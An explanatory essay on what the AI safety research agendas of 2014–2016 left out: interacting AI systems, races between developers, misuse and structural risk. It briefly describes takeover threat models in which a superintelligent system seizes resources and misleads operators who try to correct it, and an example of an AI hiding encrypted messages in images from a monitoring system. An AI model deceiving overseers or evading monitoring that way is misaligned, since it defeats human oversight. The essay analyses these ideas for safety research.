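# Multipolar and coordination problems missing from the AI safety agendas of 2014–2016

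## The early agendas and the single project they pictured

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm. Four documents written between December 2014 and July 2016 did much to set its technical agenda. Most of the problems they describe concern one AI system and the people who build and run it. They give far less space to problems that arise between parties, such as when many AI systems interact, several organisations compete to build them, or markets or institutions change around them. They give similarly little space to people using a working system to hurt someone.

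### The four documents

The earliest agenda came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) considered the prospect of a "superintelligent" system, one that outdoes the best human minds in practically every field. They asked how people can create an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, how they can specify beneficial goals formally, and how they can make sure the agent helps its programmers correct it, since the first version will certainly contain mistakes. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Most of the research they proposed is mathematical, such as work on how a program could justifiably trust a more intelligent successor. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* lists six supporting papers,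 one for each main problem area.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) was first printed in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and was the basis of an open letter that drew more than 8,000 signatures. It covers a much wider range of subjects, from unemployment and liability law to autonomous weapons and computer security. But it explains three of its four engineering headings with questions that one builder might ask about one system: "Did I build the system right?", "Did I build the right system?" and, for control, "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

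In June 2016, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published the third document, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They wanted problems that people could test on the machine-learning systems of the day. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, immediately welcomed the paper as a milestone and noted its empirical focus on accidents.

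MIRI followed in July with *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), which arranged eight research areas around the question of which design principles best ensure that a learning system's behaviour is "aligned with the interests of the operators". MIRI had announced in May that the new programme would study what would follow if techniques like those of 2016 led all the way to general intelligence, whereas its older programme made no assumption about what advanced AI would look like. According to MIRI's *New paper*, the institute planned to split its time about equally between the two.

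Taylor and colleagues credited conversations with Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems", for some of their topics, and they cited all three earlier documents. Because the four groups were not independent, their agreement is weaker evidence of a general view than it would otherwise be.

### How one system came to look like the whole problem

The single-project framing is the assumption that the safety problem is how one developer (an organisation that builds advanced AI) can make one powerful system serve its operators. In MIRI's 2014 agenda and the writings behind it, this framing rests on a three-step argument.

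In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that a machine clever enough to design better machines might set off a feedback loop, an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom added that such a loop is especially likely if the system can acquire more hardware, rewrite its software or design new hardware. Soares and Fallenstein therefore thought that people would probably write a generally intelligent system that would then become a superintelligence or build one, rather than write a superintelligence directly.

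If the loop runs fast, the project in which it starts may pull away before any rival reaches the same point. Bostrom calls the resulting lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. An actor that used this lead to shut out every rival would create a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) had earlier defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

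Finally, almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so by default a superintelligent system would have an incentive to take resources that people are using, and to mislead operators who tried to change it. Once nobody can stop it or bargain with it, its goals determine the outcome. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that the impact of a self-improving system "depends entirely upon the correctness of the original agent's reasoning" about its own modifications.

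If all this is true, the analysis can ignore the other parties. A rival's system either arrives too late to matter or is the one that matters, in which case the same design question applies to it. Laws and treaties have force only until the lead becomes decisive. That leaves only the design of one system, which explains why able people could work on that alone and believe they were working on nearly the whole problem.

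The argument leans hardest on its second step. Some years later the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, put that step into a formula. They distinguish a unipolar outcome, in which one superintelligence shapes the future, from a multipolar one, in which several do so by cooperating or fighting. (People also use the two words for the developers: a multipolar world is then one in which several of them hold comparable power.) Suppose the first powerful system attacks all potential rivals as soon as it can. The second system starts later, by some lag, and needs time to build a defence. The first one wins outright if

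attack time < lag + defence time.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a unipolar outcome is practically certain with an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, the probability falls to about 0.3 per cent. They used these figures as illustrations, not estimates, though they leaned provisionally towards values that produce a single winner.

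People also disputed the size of the lead at the time. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an October discussion in the online reading group that KatjaGrace led on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Christiano agreed that very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another participant had cited an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Christiano answered that even this would leave the team with a modest share of world output. He also thought that a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with seizing everyone else's. Russell and colleagues quoted a 2008–09 expert panel that had reported "overall skepticism about the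 prospect of an intelligence explosion", though the panel still wanted research on it. MIRI itself shifted the emphasis somewhat, mentioning Good's explosion only in a footnote in the revised text, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which kept its 2014 report number.

A small lead would change humanity's prospects as well as the number of actors. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a one in ten chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single system wins, humanity's chance is also one in ten. A large population of such systems would almost surely include some allies, about a tenth of the whole, and people might keep some influence, as small states do in coalitions. They judge the large population safer, but only if its members do not fight long wars in which humans die as bystanders.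 Whether they would fight depends on how the systems deal with one another, which even a perfect design for one of them would not settle.

### The cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues arrived at the same frame without making this argument. They thought a useful discussion did not need extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which tended to make it speculative and imprecise. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poorly designed systems. In such an accident, a designer builds a system for a particular task, and the system does something harmful that nobody expected.

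"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, so that the robot knocks over a vase to clean faster, or disables its own vision so that it finds no more mess. The objective may be right but impractical to check often. For example, the robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but not a stray phone, and it cannot ask about every object. Or the robot may learn badly, by trying out a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or by applying what it learned in the office to a factory floor, where the same behavior is dangerous. Each case involves one designer who gives one machine an objective function (the score the machine tries to raise).

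"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates its problems with a single cleaning robot. Machine-learning engineers ordinarily describe their work this way, and researchers can soon test a problem stated in these terms. Other agents appear mostly as part of the robot's surroundings. For example, the paper discusses penalising the robot for any change from the initial state of the room, but rejects the naive version because the robot would then also resist changes that other agents make. This is a good objection, but it considers those agents only from the perspective of the one robot. "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", by Taylor and colleagues, describes a more ambitious task but still pictures one system working for one group of people. A team of researchers wants the system to find a cure for Parkinson's disease, and would approve if it planned to rent computers but not if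 it planned to fill the biosphere with robotic laboratories.

The early agendas pictured a single project because of both a theory about how power would concentrate and a habit of engineering. Rejecting the intelligence explosion would therefore not have been enough to lead a reader back to the problems this framing leaves out.

### Four gaps

One such problem is interaction among many AI systems. Suppose two second-hand bookshops let programs set their prices. The first owner wants to charge 10 per cent more than the rival shop, and the second wants to charge 2 per cent less. Each time both programs update, the price of a book that both shops stock rises by 7.8 per cent. After thirty rounds the book costs more than nine times its original price, even though each program has done exactly what its owner asked.

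Competing developers also need shared safety standards, which are rules or practices that several of them adopt by agreement or by law. For example, two coach companies bidding for the same school route would both prefer their drivers rested, but if only one pays for rest, it must charge more and loses the contract. A legal limit on driving hours binds both companies, so neither loses the contract by obeying it.

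Misuse is harm that a person does on purpose using an AI system. For example, a swindler might ask a letter-writing program for a message to pensioners in the style of their bank, and the program might write it well. The formula about "the interests of the operators" does not protect the pensioners here, because the swindler is the operator.

Structural risk is the hardest of the four to see. It is harm that comes from how AI changes incentives and institutions, and it needs neither a faulty system nor a malicious user. Suppose job-seekers use a program to write their applications, and each sends two hundred instead of ten. Employers then buy another program to screen them. An applicant who carefully writes her own letters now has little chance of a person reading them, even though everyone acted sensibly and all the software worked.

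The categories overlap. For example, competition that pushes developers to neglect safety is a structural cause of harm, and a shared standard is one of the remedies.

### Two developers and a table

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows why good intentions may not be enough. Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 10. If both work at the same speed, each gets 5. If only one skips safety testing, it releases first and gets 8, and the other gets 2. Each developer that skips testing also adds ten percentage points to the chance of a serious accident, which would cost each developer 20, whoever caused it. Each decision to skip testing therefore has an expected cost of 2 (a tenth of 20) to A and 2 to B. These invented numbers give the following payoffs.

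| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 6 |
| **A cuts safety** | A 6, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Both developers want a safe outcome, since each would lose four times its half of the market in an accident. But if B is careful, A gets 5 by being careful and 6 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by cutting corners. A therefore gains a point by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut corners and get 1 each, when they could each have had 5 by being careful.

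This pattern of payoffs is the prisoner's dilemma. The outcome in which both developers cut safety is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no party can do better by changing its own choice alone. It is the only one in the table, because in each of the other three cells at least one developer gains by switching. More generally, in a social dilemma each party does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates. A development race is a social dilemma in which developers gain speed by spending less on safety. Soares and Fallenstein also discuss the prisoner's dilemma, but between a program and its exact copy, as a puzzle about how an agent should reason.

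Part of the problem is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the party who chooses. When A cuts safety, B bears 2 points of the added risk, which A does not count. Amodei and colleagues applied the same idea to their office robot, describing avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities. The table also leaves out the public, so its payoffs would be the same even if the accident did 1,000 points of harm to bystanders.

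The result depends on the numbers. Cutting gains a developer 3 points of market share, so if each developer would lose more than 30 points in an accident, the extra risk outweighs the gain and both will be careful out of self-interest. If finishing first gives a decisive lead, and with it all 10 points, cutting gains 5, and the loss from an accident must exceed 50 before self-interest favors care. A world that ends up unipolar may therefore go through a multipolar period first, with a sharper race because the winner takes everything.

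The dilemma in the original table can be removed in two ways without changing the developers' motives. One is an enforced standard with a fine of 2 for cutting, which makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. A bare promise would not work, because it changes none of the payoffs. The other is to reduce how much of the market a careful developer loses to a hasty one, and the research that the four documents called for helps with this. If better methods cut that loss from 3 points to 1, cutting would yield 4 and care would yield 5, so the dilemma would be gone. If they reduced it only to 2.5, both developers would still cut.

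## What the four agendas of 2014–2016 said about the missing problems

Only one of the four documents mentions that developers may have a reason to skimp on safety, and it does so in a single sentence. That sentence is in the 2014 text, where Soares and Fallenstein explained why they focused on tools for building aligned systems. They thought people might learn enough about intelligence to set off an intelligence explosion before understanding reliable reasoning, and that teams might then have "incentives to cut corners or take risks". They added that these incentives could be dangerous, cited chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and moved on to how little research people were doing on alignment.

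The sentence does not appear in the revised version, "Agent Foundations". At the same point in the argument, Soares and Fallenstein warn only that people might build powerful systems long before they have the tools to use them safely. The danger is still one of timing, but the warning no longer mentions bad incentives. Someone who blamed bad incentives might look for a way to change them, but if the safety tools are merely late, the obvious remedy is to work faster on the tools, which is what the agenda proposes. The change may not have been deliberate. Soares and Fallenstein also shortened their closing discussion and moved this argument to the introduction, and they could have lost the sentence in the process.

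### MIRI's footnotes

Soares and Fallenstein did write about several agents at once, in their pages on decision theory. They ask what a program should do when it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If the payoffs are those of the two developers in the table above, a program that uses standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and cuts safety, just as the developers did. But the copy runs the same code and will make the same move, so either both are careful and get 5 each, or both cut safety and get 1 each. A program that took this into account would be careful.

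The authors then make the case less tidy and ask about an opponent that makes the same move only 98 per cent of the time. With the same payoffs, a program that counts on the match expects 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 from being careful and 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 6 = 1.1 from cutting. More generally, if p is the chance of a match, being careful wins when

5p > p + 6(1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above 60 per cent. The hard part is to say when a program is entitled to count on the match at all, since its own move does not cause the other one. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal theory that would settle this. They also cited a recent result on programs that can read each other's source code and cooperate without being open to exploitation.

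In a footnote they grant that this is "a multi-agent scenario" and that one could call the problem game-theoretic. But their goal is a procedure that finds the best action for a single agent in every setting, and game theory "informs, but does not define" the work. They do not ask what happens when systems that different developers built for different people interact, or how those people might agree on rules beforehand. The result also does not carry over to a development race without further argument, because rival developers are not copies of one another and nobody knows how closely their decisions match.

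The other pair of agents in the agenda is a system and its more intelligent successor. The natural argument for trusting the successor is that it reasons in a similar way to the original system, that this reasoning is sound, and that its conclusions are therefore sound too. In formal logic this argument leads to inconsistency, for reasons that go back to Gödel's work on what a formal system can prove about itself. This is a problem of trust between two AI systems, but both come from the same project, and the successor is supposed to carry on its parent's work.

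Soares and Fallenstein say less about whose preferences the system should learn. The main text refers to "its operators", and a footnote adds "Or of all humans, or of all sapient creatures, etc." They held that people need a solution to value learning whichever answer is right. In the revision, they called such a solution a practical necessity and added a footnote suggesting that "aligned" should perhaps mean aligned with the interests of all sentient beings, including animals and any sentient machines.

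A system must be able to learn one person's preferences before it can learn everybody's, but with many stakeholders (people with a claim on how the system behaves, whether or not they operate it), someone also has to decide how to combine what they want. If two flatmates share a thermostat and one wants 17 degrees and the other 23, a perfect model of each of them does not determine what the temperature should be.

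The authors come closest to discussing misuse in a short passage at the end of their discussion of value learning. They warn that operators with total control over a superintelligent system would hold unprecedented power, and they call this a "moral hazard of extraordinary proportions". In the 2014 text, they say it is important to consider building agents that also act in the interest of all humanity. In the slightly firmer revision, they say it is important to design them that way.

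In both versions, Soares and Fallenstein then leave "the philosophical questions" aside. But much of this question concerns who can inspect the system, who can dismiss the operators and which court could stop them, and these are not philosophical matters. Just before this passage, they list uncertainty about morality as an open problem, with a formal statement and a reference for further reading, but they give the moral hazard no such entry.

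Both versions of the agenda end by reversing Weld and Etzioni's 1994 remark that society will reject autonomous agents unless someone has a credible means of making them safe. What if society fails to reject unsafe ones? This question concerns buyers, regulators and public opinion as much as machines. The agenda uses it to call for more research on alignment.

### The wider agenda of Russell, Dewey and Tegmark

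Russell and colleagues give these subjects much more space, and a good part of their article would now count as work on structural risk. They ask in what order jobs will be automated, how this will affect wages, and whether automation will push incomes further towards a power law, in which a few people receive a very large share. They also want research on how AI that predicts human and market behaviour might disrupt finance and insurance, and on whether output per head still measures what matters in a heavily automated economy.

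One of their questions about autonomous weapons is whether such weapons would reduce "political aversion to conflict". If leaders go to war more readily because fewer of their own soldiers will die, the weapons cause harm even if every one of them works as designed.

The article also discusses misuse. Russell and colleagues ask whether autonomous weapons would become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists. They think people will probably use machine learning in cyberattacks, and they name attacks between states and private actors as a risk from near-future systems. In the longer term, they suspect AI-based attacks may be extremely effective, though they think cryptography favours the defender.

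But they define the engineering subject of security as preventing intentional manipulation "by unauthorized parties". This definition covers a thief who breaks into a company's network, but not the swindler with the letter-writing program, because he is authorized to use it.

Russell and colleagues briefly mention interaction among AI systems twice. They expect that networked systems will have to manage their trust in one another, and suggest research on computational reputation models, which estimate how reliable a partner is from its record. They also cite work on how devices in a wireless sensor network can establish trust from observed behaviour. In the long-term part, they list the question of how a system should take into account correlations between its behaviour and that of other agents. Most of their references for this question are to the same theoretical work as MIRI's puzzle about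 the copy.

The article does not discuss development races, though it comes close to the subject at three points. The word "race" appears in the body only in the phrase "race, class, and gender", in a discussion of who may lose from automation.

The first is a question about self-driving cars. A car may have to trade a small probability of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property, and Russell and colleagues ask whether such trade-offs should be "the subject of national standards". A national standard would bind every car maker, so it would effectively be a shared safety standard. But they present it as a way for the public to settle a moral question and don't mention competition between car makers.

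They also list criteria for judging a policy, including whether others can verify compliance and whether anyone can enforce it, but they do not apply these criteria to any rule for developers. These are the right criteria for a shared standard. In the example of the two developers, a fine of 2 for cutting safety works only if someone can see who cut it.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" says that once AI becomes commercially valuable, even small improvements are worth large sums of money, which prompts greater investment in research. It calls this a "virtuous cycle". The same sums also raise the reward for releasing a product before a rival does.

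The article also confines economics, law, ethics and policy to its part on short-term priorities. The long-term part, on systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, has only four headings, all on engineering: verification, validity, security and control. Russell and colleagues describe the long-term research as additional to the earlier topics, so they may have expected economists and lawyers to continue their work. But they give those researchers no new questions about the period when the stakes would be highest. A reader who cared mainly about very powerful AI would have found a list of priorities not much wider than MIRI's.

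### What the two papers of 2016 mention in passing

Amodei and colleagues excluded misuse by defining their subject, accidents, as unintended. Their definition therefore doesn't cover a system that hurts people as its builder intended.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" states the problem of interaction quite fully in a paragraph headed "Multi-Agent Approaches", part of its discussion of how to stop an office robot from causing side effects. It says the real goal is to "understand all the other agents (including humans)" and avoid harming their interests, since the robot need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

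"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" then offers two ideas, both involving far fewer parties. One is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine and a person play a game together and the machine tries to achieve the person's goal without knowing at the start what it is. The other is a "reward autoencoder". An ordinary autoencoder compresses data into a code and reconstructs the data from it. Here the robot's actions serve as the code, and an observer should be able to reconstruct the robot's goal from them. The hope is that actions with many side effects would be harder to decode, so training would discourage them. Legible goals might also help systems from different developers deal with one another, but the paper does not mention this use.

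Elsewhere, the paper describes several agents as parts of one machine. For example, a "reward agent" could search for situations that the learning system rates highly and a person would not. A top-level agent could also delegate work to sub-agents, which delegate in turn. In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues draw an "intriguing analogy" between the risk that sub-agents fail to serve the top-level agent's goals and the risk that the top-level agent fails to serve the human's. This is an early description of a delegation problem, although one designer still owns all the agents and can change any of them.

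Near its end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists six related problems, with a line or two for each: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. The entry on abuse concerns how to prevent people from using machine-learning systems to attack or harm others, and its only reference is an open letter on autonomous weapons. A footnote distinguishes abuse from security. If a criminal fools a face-recognition system, that is a security problem, but if he trains a "smart hacker" system to break into a website, that is abuse. Because the criminal in the abuse example builds his own system, the example does not raise the question of what a developer should do when it offers a capable system to strangers.

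*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* asks, under "Policy", how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning. It does not discuss development races or shared standards, but two of its remarks are relevant to them. It warns that small accidents could cause "a justified loss of trust in automated systems". Careful developers would suffer from that loss along with careless ones, which is the externality in the two-developer table, but the paper mentions it only as a reason to prevent accidents. The paper also praises researchers who formally verified the US federal aircraft collision avoidance system. Such a system depends on rival airlines following common rules, but Amodei and colleagues are interested in the mathematics, and they note that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning.

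Taylor and colleagues focus even more narrowly on the operators. None of their eight research topics concerns competing developers, criminals or institutions. They say in one clause that systems should follow their operators' intentions "without posing risks to society at large", but the topics develop only the part about following operators' intentions.

The operator frame assumes that the operator is trustworthy, as the discussion of human imitation in "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" shows. The paper considers giving a system the objective of doing what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think. If the system optimises this correctly, the outcome is no worse than if that person had the system's capabilities. This is reassuring only if the person is kind and sensible, so the word "trusted" sets aside the whole problem of misuse.

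Two of the examples Taylor and colleagues give do involve other parties. The first extends a well-known parable in which a neural network seems to have learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but has really learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Taylor and colleagues suppose that the Soviets hear about the network and start disguising their tanks. They compare this with spammers, who rewrite their messages to get past a filter. Both cases are strategic, because an opponent adapts to the system, but Taylor and colleagues are interested in the statistical consequence, that the data no longer resemble the training data.

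The other example has three AI systems. System A makes pictures of cats, and system B checks that A is not using them to send secret messages to system C. Changing the last binary digit of each number in a picture file makes no visible difference, so A can hide a message in those digits. If A encrypts the message with C's public key, nobody without C's private key can tell it from random digits. A picture with no hidden message also has random digits there, so B cannot tell whether a picture contains a message, even if B is more intelligent than A.

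Taylor and colleagues call this example "somewhat less plausible" than their main one, a program that plagiarises novels. They use it to show that an overseer needs more than superior intelligence, because some bad actions are easier to commit than to detect. Any rule against secret communication between AI systems would also be hard to enforce, since an inspector would be in B's position.

Taylor and colleagues also come close to identifying the cause of a development race. Citing Christiano, they warn that if alignment techniques do not keep up with more intelligent systems, a large gap will open between what people can achieve safely and what they can achieve efficiently. In the two-developer table, this gap is the three points of lost market share. They explain why the gap would exist but do not discuss the rival who would benefit from it.

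### The four gaps side by side

In the table below, "treated" means an agenda sets out research questions on a problem at some length, and "mentioned" means it raises the problem in passing.

| | Soares and Fallenstein (2014 text) | Russell and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interaction among many AI systems** | Treated, as a question about one agent's choice | Mentioned: trust between networked systems, correlated behaviour | Mentioned: "Multi-Agent Approaches" | Mentioned: disguised tanks, three communicating systems |
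| **Shared safety standards** | Mentioned: the incentive to cut corners, but no remedy; absent from the revision | Absent | Absent | Absent from the eight topics |
| **Misuse** | Mentioned: the moral hazard of total control | Treated, briefly: weapons and cyberattack | Mentioned: "Abuse" and its footnote | Absent from the eight topics |
| **Structural risk** | Mentioned: society may accept unsafe systems | Treated: jobs, inequality, aversion to war | Mentioned: "Policy" | Absent from the eight topics |

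The row on shared standards has the least in it. No document proposes a standard for competing developers. Only one mentioned the incentive behind the problem, and a revision removed that sentence.

### The authors' reasons

MIRI chose its topics by explicit criteria. Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that were tractable (concrete enough for immediate progress), uncrowded (studied by few others), and focused (useful for designing aligned systems in particular rather than intelligent systems in general). They also wanted problems that people could not safely leave to an AI system. For example, nobody should ask a system that may have reasons to deceive its programmers to work out how to prevent such deception.

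Because of these tests, MIRI's agenda leaves out some work that it considers vital. It calls program verification "absolutely crucial" for reliable software, but omits it because an active community was already studying it. A subject's absence from the agenda therefore doesn't prove that MIRI thought it unimportant.

Development races would have passed some of these tests. The basic problem fits in a table with four cells, so at least part of it is tractable. People also cannot leave it to a superintelligent system, because the race takes place before such a system exists. But development races would have failed the focus test, because an audit, a treaty or a liability law does not help anyone design an aligned system, although it may affect whether a developer bothers to. The focus test therefore excluded the whole subject, regardless of how much it mattered.

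Amodei and colleagues wanted testable problems. They wrote that they "strongly support" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but that they were discussing another class of problem. Taylor and colleagues said their list was not exhaustive and referred readers to Russell and colleagues for a more general overview.

This defence relies on a division of labour, which is reasonable for most of the gaps. A researcher who knows how to stop a robot from breaking vases has no special skill in drafting treaties, and a paper that tried to cover everything would have helped nobody begin. But a division of labour needs someone to do the other part. The reference that Taylor and colleagues gave contains several pages of questions about unemployment and autonomous weapons, but nothing about developers cutting corners.

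A more ambitious defence is that aligning one system is a precondition for solving the other problems. Suppose two governments agree that their AI systems will not attack each other's power grids. If neither government can make its system obey, the agreement is worthless. Likewise, a regulator cannot require a safety method that nobody has invented. On this view, the early agendas were right to start with aligning a single system, and the other problems could wait.

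The argument is sound for some of the cases. Two systems cannot keep a bargain on behalf of their principals (the people they act for) unless each does what its principals want. But the argument fails for misuse, where better alignment with the operator may make things worse, because a program that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a swindler than one that often misunderstands them. It also fails for the two bookshops, whose pricing programs already did exactly what their owners asked.

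Some standards can be set before a technical solution exists. The law limits coach drivers' hours, for example, even though no one can stop drivers from getting tired. Similarly, developers could agree to test systems before release, or to delay a release when they do not understand the results, without knowing how to align a superintelligence.

Timing is another reason not to wait. Soares and Fallenstein answered the complaint that their own work was premature by asking readers to imagine the chagrin if, in a few decades, a mature theory were urgently needed and the field was no further along. They thought it wise to approach such problems as soon as they looked approachable. Agreements between rivals may also take decades, so the same reasoning supports starting on them early.

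### How a choice of scope could become a definition

Critics can accept all these reasons for limiting a paper to accidents and still object to its later influence. If the paper becomes the standard introduction to "AI safety", readers may come to think that safety means preventing accidents, and that people who study races, misuse or institutions are working on something else.

The wording of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives this objection some support. The paper is about accidents, which are only part of what its title covers. In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues write that people often refer to mitigating accident risk as "AI safety" in public discussions, and they use the broader term that way in the rest of the paper.

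The same passage is also evidence against the objection. The paper reported a usage that already existed, so it can hardly have invented it. It lists abuse and policy under "Related Problems in Safety", which implies that safety includes more than accidents. Krakovna's remark about the paper's focus on accidents suggests that at least one early reader saw the limit clearly.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) is better evidence of how people later used the term "AI safety". Raji and Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute, describe AI safety as the prevention of failures due to accidents in which a system departs unexpectedly from its designer's intent. They say that the AI community is increasingly preoccupied with this concept and that the scheme of Amodei and colleagues is commonly cited. For them, "AI safety" had come to mean what the 2016 paper covered. Their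 short workshop paper is dated 2024, but its references run only to 2020, so it is better evidence about the field's first years than about its present state.

Raji and Dobbe looked for real cases that fitted three of the five concrete problems. For safe exploration, the problem of a system that does damage while it learns, they chose two fatal car crashes. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Besides these technical and human failures, Uber's managers rarely checked afterwards how their operators had behaved, though they had the means to do so. American accident investigators gave the cause as the company's "inadequate safety culture".

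The other crash happened in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any moment but did not. Researchers on interruptible agents try to guarantee this kind of override. Investigators named overreliance on automation as a key cause and found that Tesla's steering-wheel monitoring did not keep drivers engaged. In both cases, people did not use a working safety mechanism that was available to them.

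For side effects, Raji and Dobbe discuss the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. A class action accused Netflix of exposing subscribers' private records. This case differs from that of a well-meaning designer who forgets about a vase. According to Raji and Dobbe, those who control a system sometimes knowingly put their own priorities above the well-being of people with less influence. They doubt that Netflix would have compromised without the legal pressure, and note that screen addiction, which carries less legal risk, had not meaningfully changed what companies do.

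They also count harms that occur before a system acts. Developers of face recognition collect millions of faces, and poorly paid workers label disturbing images. Even a well-chosen objective function for the finished robot does not help these people.

Their case for scalable oversight, where the true objective takes too many resources to check often, is less convincing. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent 62 million dollars over five years on an IBM Watson tool for recommending cancer treatment. Privacy law kept the tool from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a highly effective new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change the program's advice. This failure, in which advice no longer fits because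 the world has changed, is close to what Amodei and colleagues call distributional shift, another of their five problems. Their vocabulary therefore describes this case reasonably well, although the hospital could also have asked whether the task suited machine learning.

Raji and Dobbe picked a few cases to match the descriptions, so they cannot show how often accidents have organisational causes. But in their cases, an investigator who looked only for a wrong objective or a faulty learning process would have missed the official causes of two deaths. They conclude that safety research concentrates too much on "the developer's control", and that a small group of developers and entrepreneurs should not decide alone what counts as safe in public spaces.

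Raji and Dobbe's criticism applies less well to the early agendas as a group. Before the Florida crash, Russell and colleagues had published an article calling for research on handing control from an automated car to its driver. Raji and Dobbe tested only a narrower view than the one in that article, which had thousands of supporters.

Only some of the gaps therefore seem deliberate. Amodei and colleagues named misuse and social consequences and knowingly left them to others. Soares and Fallenstein saw that total control by a few people was dangerous, but set the matter aside because they regarded it as philosophy. Neither explanation covers the omission of races between developers. All four documents cite Bostrom's book, and MIRI's authors cited the relevant chapter for exactly this point, yet none of them wrote that the subject belonged to somebody else. Raji and Dobbe, who wanted a broader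 account of safety, do not discuss races either. Uber's managers neglected their own safety procedures while other companies were also developing self-driving cars, and nobody in this exchange asks whether competition contributed to that neglect.

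## What was already known by 2016 about races and interacting programs

Fourteen months before MIRI published its first agenda, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a mathematical model of developers who cut corners to beat each other. The report came from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that Bostrom directed at Oxford. MIRI publicised it on its own website and noted that Shulman had contributed while he was a MIRI research fellow. The journal version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016, the same year as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

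*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, January 2014), a paper from the same circle, set out a theory of how programs with different owners might cooperate. Four of its six authors later helped write the agendas: Benja Fallenstein worked on MIRI's first, Paul Christiano on "Concrete Problems", and Patrick LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky on MIRI's second. Ignorance therefore cannot explain why the agendas left so much of this out.

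### Bostrom's two chapters and a workshop

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has one chapter on multipolar outcomes and another on strategy. In the first, he compares workers with horses. Carriages and ploughs kept horses useful for centuries, until cars and tractors did the same jobs more cheaply and the horse population collapsed. If an employer can copy a program that does a clerk's job, the clerk's wage may fall to what it costs to run the copy, which could be less than the clerk needs for food. People who own capital might become very rich. But anyone who can pay for the hardware can copy a digital mind, so the number of such minds might grow until each earns barely enough to keep itself running. Malthus had made the same argument about human populations. Bostrom also worries that competition would favour whichever minds work most cheaply, and that these might not enjoy anything or even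 be conscious.

Bostrom thought a multipolar world might not stay multipolar. One power might gain a decisive lead in a later wave of technology, or the powers might unite by treaty. A treaty would need enforcement, and he thought advanced AI might help with that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still cites his book for the idea that AI could let states make binding commitments.

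Bostrom's strategy chapter, which Soares and Fallenstein cited on cutting corners, described how a project that fears a rival will overtake it may spend less on controlling its system, and summarised the model of Armstrong and colleagues in a box. Bostrom thought the danger would be worse with more competitors, a closer contest, and teams that would hate to lose to each other. He also thought a government might even attack a foreign project before it succeeds. He recommended collaboration between projects, and a principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

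On 26 January 2015, about a month after MIRI's agenda, the research group AI Impacts held a workshop on multipolar AI. Katja Grace, who had led the online reading group on Bostrom's book, ran it. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* groups about thirty suggestions from the workshop into three parts: how a multipolar world might come about, what would happen in it, and how to make it safe.

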